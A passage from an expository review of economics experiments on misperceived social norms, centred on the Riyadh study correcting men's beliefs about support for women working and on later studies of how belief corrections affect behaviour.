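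Many people only partly match others' contributions. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, attribute the usual decline of contributions in repeated games to people who want to give somewhat less than the others. Suppose everyone gives 90% of what they expect others to give, and expects others to repeat their last contribution. Contributions that start at 50% of the players' money then fall to 45% in the second round and 19% by the tenth. Cooperation in such a group depends partly on people overestimating what others will give.

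### Women's jobs in Saudi Arabia

*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) is the best-known attempt to correct a paid guess. In October 2017 the researchers brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30 men from the same area. On average, each man knew 15 of the others in his session. The men answered anonymously on their own phones whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many of the others in the session had agreed. The closest guess won a $20 gift card.

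Of the men, 87% agreed, but the average guess was 63%, a signed error of −24 points. About 72% guessed too low. Giving a prize for the closest guess was a poor payment rule, but it hardly explains why so many men guessed too low.

The researchers then showed a random half of the men how many people in their session had agreed. Afterwards, every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that would email her job openings outside the home. Three to five months later, the survey company phoned the men again and reached 381 whose answers the researchers could match to the first survey.

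| | Men who didn't see the true share | Men who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed wife up for the job service, same day | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Wife had since applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had since had an interview for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife now worked outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Average guess of neighbours' support, unpaid | 43.9% | 56.6% |

The difference in sign-ups came from the men who hadn't overestimated support. Their sign-up rate rose from 21.4% to 33.5%. Among men who had guessed too high, it fell from 30.9% to 28.2%, which could easily be chance. The difference between the two groups' changes could also be chance, since only 126 men had guessed too high. But the men who received a larger upward correction also responded more, as we would expect if their guesses were real beliefs.

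The later results are harder to interpret. The interview percentages represent 2 wives in one group and 11 in the other, and the husbands reported all of these outcomes. The men who saw the true share had also signed up for the job service more often, so some of the extra applications may have come from its emails rather than from a lasting change in belief. Bursztyn and colleagues think the service doesn't fully explain the results, because these men still gave higher guesses about their neighbours and were more willing, in a hypothetical question, to sign their wives up for driving lessons.

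The correction had no clear effect on wives' employment. The men also reported whether their wives had worked outside the home at the time of the first survey. Among men who saw the true share, the number with wives working outside the home rose from 17 to 18, and among the others it fell from 15 to 14. The sample was too small to rule out a gain of a few points.

The benchmark here is men's stated opinion rather than their behaviour. To check that the men weren't just giving a polite answer, the researchers surveyed about 1,500 married men across the country. Some saw three statements about the labour market and said how many they agreed with, without saying which. Others saw the same three plus the statement about women. The difference between the two groups' average counts shows what share agreed with the extra statement, without revealing any individual's view. That share was 80%, compared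 with 82% when the researchers asked directly. The average guess of the share who agreed was again about 25 points too low.

Far fewer men acted on this opinion than reported it in the survey. Only 4% of the wives in the national sample worked outside the home. A man who judged his neighbours by what he saw them do would have underestimated their support, but he would have been right that few of them acted on it. If men had been paid to guess what share of others would give up $5 for the job service, their guesses could have been checked against behaviour, and a guess of 63% would have been far too high.

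A second experiment used a company's records instead of husbands' reports. A survey firm offered about 300 women a choice between a one-day job phoning people from home and a similar job interviewing people in malls for 20% more pay. Telling a random group of them that 82% of young married men supported women working outside the home raised the share who chose the mall job from 18% to 33%, and the share who turned up to do it from 15% to 26%.

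### Beliefs move more than behaviour

Corrections moved beliefs in the direction the researchers intended in all but one of the papers that Bursztyn and Yang could compare. In about 40% of the studies that recorded the truth, people moved at least halfway towards it. People did not overshoot the truth in any of the studies that recorded it.

Changes in behaviour are smaller and more varied. To compare them, the review uses the persuasion rate, which estimates what share of the people who could still be persuaded changed their behaviour:

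*f* = 100 × (*y*ₜ − *y*ᴄ)/(*e*ₜ − *e*ᴄ) × 1/(1 − *y*₀)

Here *y*ₜ and *y*ᴄ are the shares of the treated and control groups who took the action, *e*ₜ and *e*ᴄ are the shares who received the information, and *y*₀ is the share who would have acted without it. For the Saudi sign-ups, everyone in the treated group and nobody in the control group received the information, so the rate is 100 × 0.085/0.765, or 11%. The same calculation gives 11% for job applications and 2% for employment.

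The persuasion rates in the review run from 0% to 50%, and about a third are above 10%. Nearly all of those come from studies that measured behaviour immediately after the correction. For example, correcting people's beliefs about immigrants had a persuasion rate of 23% in a study that measured the result in the same survey. A study that informed Italian voters about politicians and measured the result more than a week later had a rate of 0.4%.

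This doesn't prove that the effects fade, because the studies with a delay also differed in other ways. For example, they were more often about politics. Very few researchers measured the same behaviour both immediately and later. People may forget the correction, or they may keep the new belief and find another reason to act as before. Bursztyn and Yang give the example of someone who learns that immigrants commit less crime than he thought, and then objects to them for taking jobs instead. Participants who have just read a correction may also do what they think the researchers want.

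### Newer studies of corrections

*Norms Behind Closed Doors* (Boltz, Bustelo and colleagues, 2026) tested a correction much like the Saudi one among 1,732 couples with young children in Bogotá. Almost everyone supported mothers working, but both men and women underestimated others' support, especially the support of men. Men who received feedback about actual local attitudes were 9 percentage points more likely to put their wife forward for a career-building course instead of themselves, but women's own choices barely changed. One to two months later, women who had received the feedback reported searching harder for work, though most of the effect was among women who already had jobs or were looking for one.

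In *A Family of Norms*, Alkhuzam, Incekara-Hafalir and Wang (2023) suggest one reason why such corrections might not have larger effects. They surveyed 477 students at a university in Riyadh and paid the most accurate guesser. The students again underestimated support for women working outside the home. But most also believed that family life suffers when a mother works full time, and they guessed fairly accurately that other students believed this too. Correcting their underestimate didn't make students more positive about working mothers, and on one question it made them more negative. A man may learn that his neighbours think women should be allowed to work and still expect them to criticise a mother who does.

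Some corrections change beliefs but not behaviour. Lepinteur and Powdthavee (2025), in *What Others Need*, found that about 85% of Americans underestimated how much income other people say they need for a good life. Participants who learned the real figures revised their beliefs considerably, but on average they didn't support more redistribution or donate differently. The researchers report that responses varied, partly with whether people found the information credible. The evidence for this variation is weaker than the evidence for the average result, because people decide whether to trust a correction only after seeing it, and those who trust it may differ from the rest in other ways.

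### When the truth is discouraging

When people are shown the true figure, they learn that a view or behaviour is more common than they thought if they guessed too low, or less common if they guessed too high. Galdikiene, Jaraite and Kajackaite (2026), in *Pluralistic ignorance and climate policies*, compared how people who had guessed too low and too high responded in an experiment on carbon taxes with 1,587 American Democrats and Republicans. Participants guessed what share of registered voters supported a carbon tax, and the most accurate 5% earned 50 cents each. Some then saw the true figure. All participants, whether or not they saw it, divided $10 between themselves and a group that campaigns for climate policies.

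The information made beliefs more accurate, but average donations fell slightly, though the drop could be due to chance. People who had underestimated support gave no more than before, while those who had overestimated it gave less. Galdikiene and colleagues suggest that reducing a gift is easier than increasing it, because giving less leaves people with more money, and that people dislike paying when others don't.

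The correction also made people more willing to discuss climate policy, even though it made some of them less willing to pay for it. They asked for less money to join a video discussion of the policy with someone from their own party.

Galdikiene and colleagues also describe a 2007 study by Schultz and others, in which households learned how their electricity use compared with their neighbours'. Households that had used more than average cut back, and those that had used less began to use more.

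The average effect of a correction therefore depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose that 60% of people support a policy, and that half of the participants guess 40% and the other half guess 80%. Correcting everyone raises half of the beliefs by 20 points and lowers the rest by 20, so the average belief doesn't change. If participants who learn that support is higher than they thought give the same as before, and those who learn that it is lower give a dollar less, average giving still falls by 50 cents. The average signed error, unlike the average absolute error, shows which way a correction will move the average belief.

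Most men in Riyadh had guessed too low, so the truth was encouraging to them. Correcting beliefs about dishonesty should also help, because most Americans overestimate how many people lie for money. If people lie partly because they think others do, accurate figures should make them more honest on average. But the participants in six countries who expected the Japanese to be very cooperative would probably have cooperated less with them if they had known the truth.

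Learning that others will contribute can make people less likely to do so when a group needs only a few contributors. In a public goods game that requires three contributors, a selfish player who learns that three others will contribute does best to keep the money.
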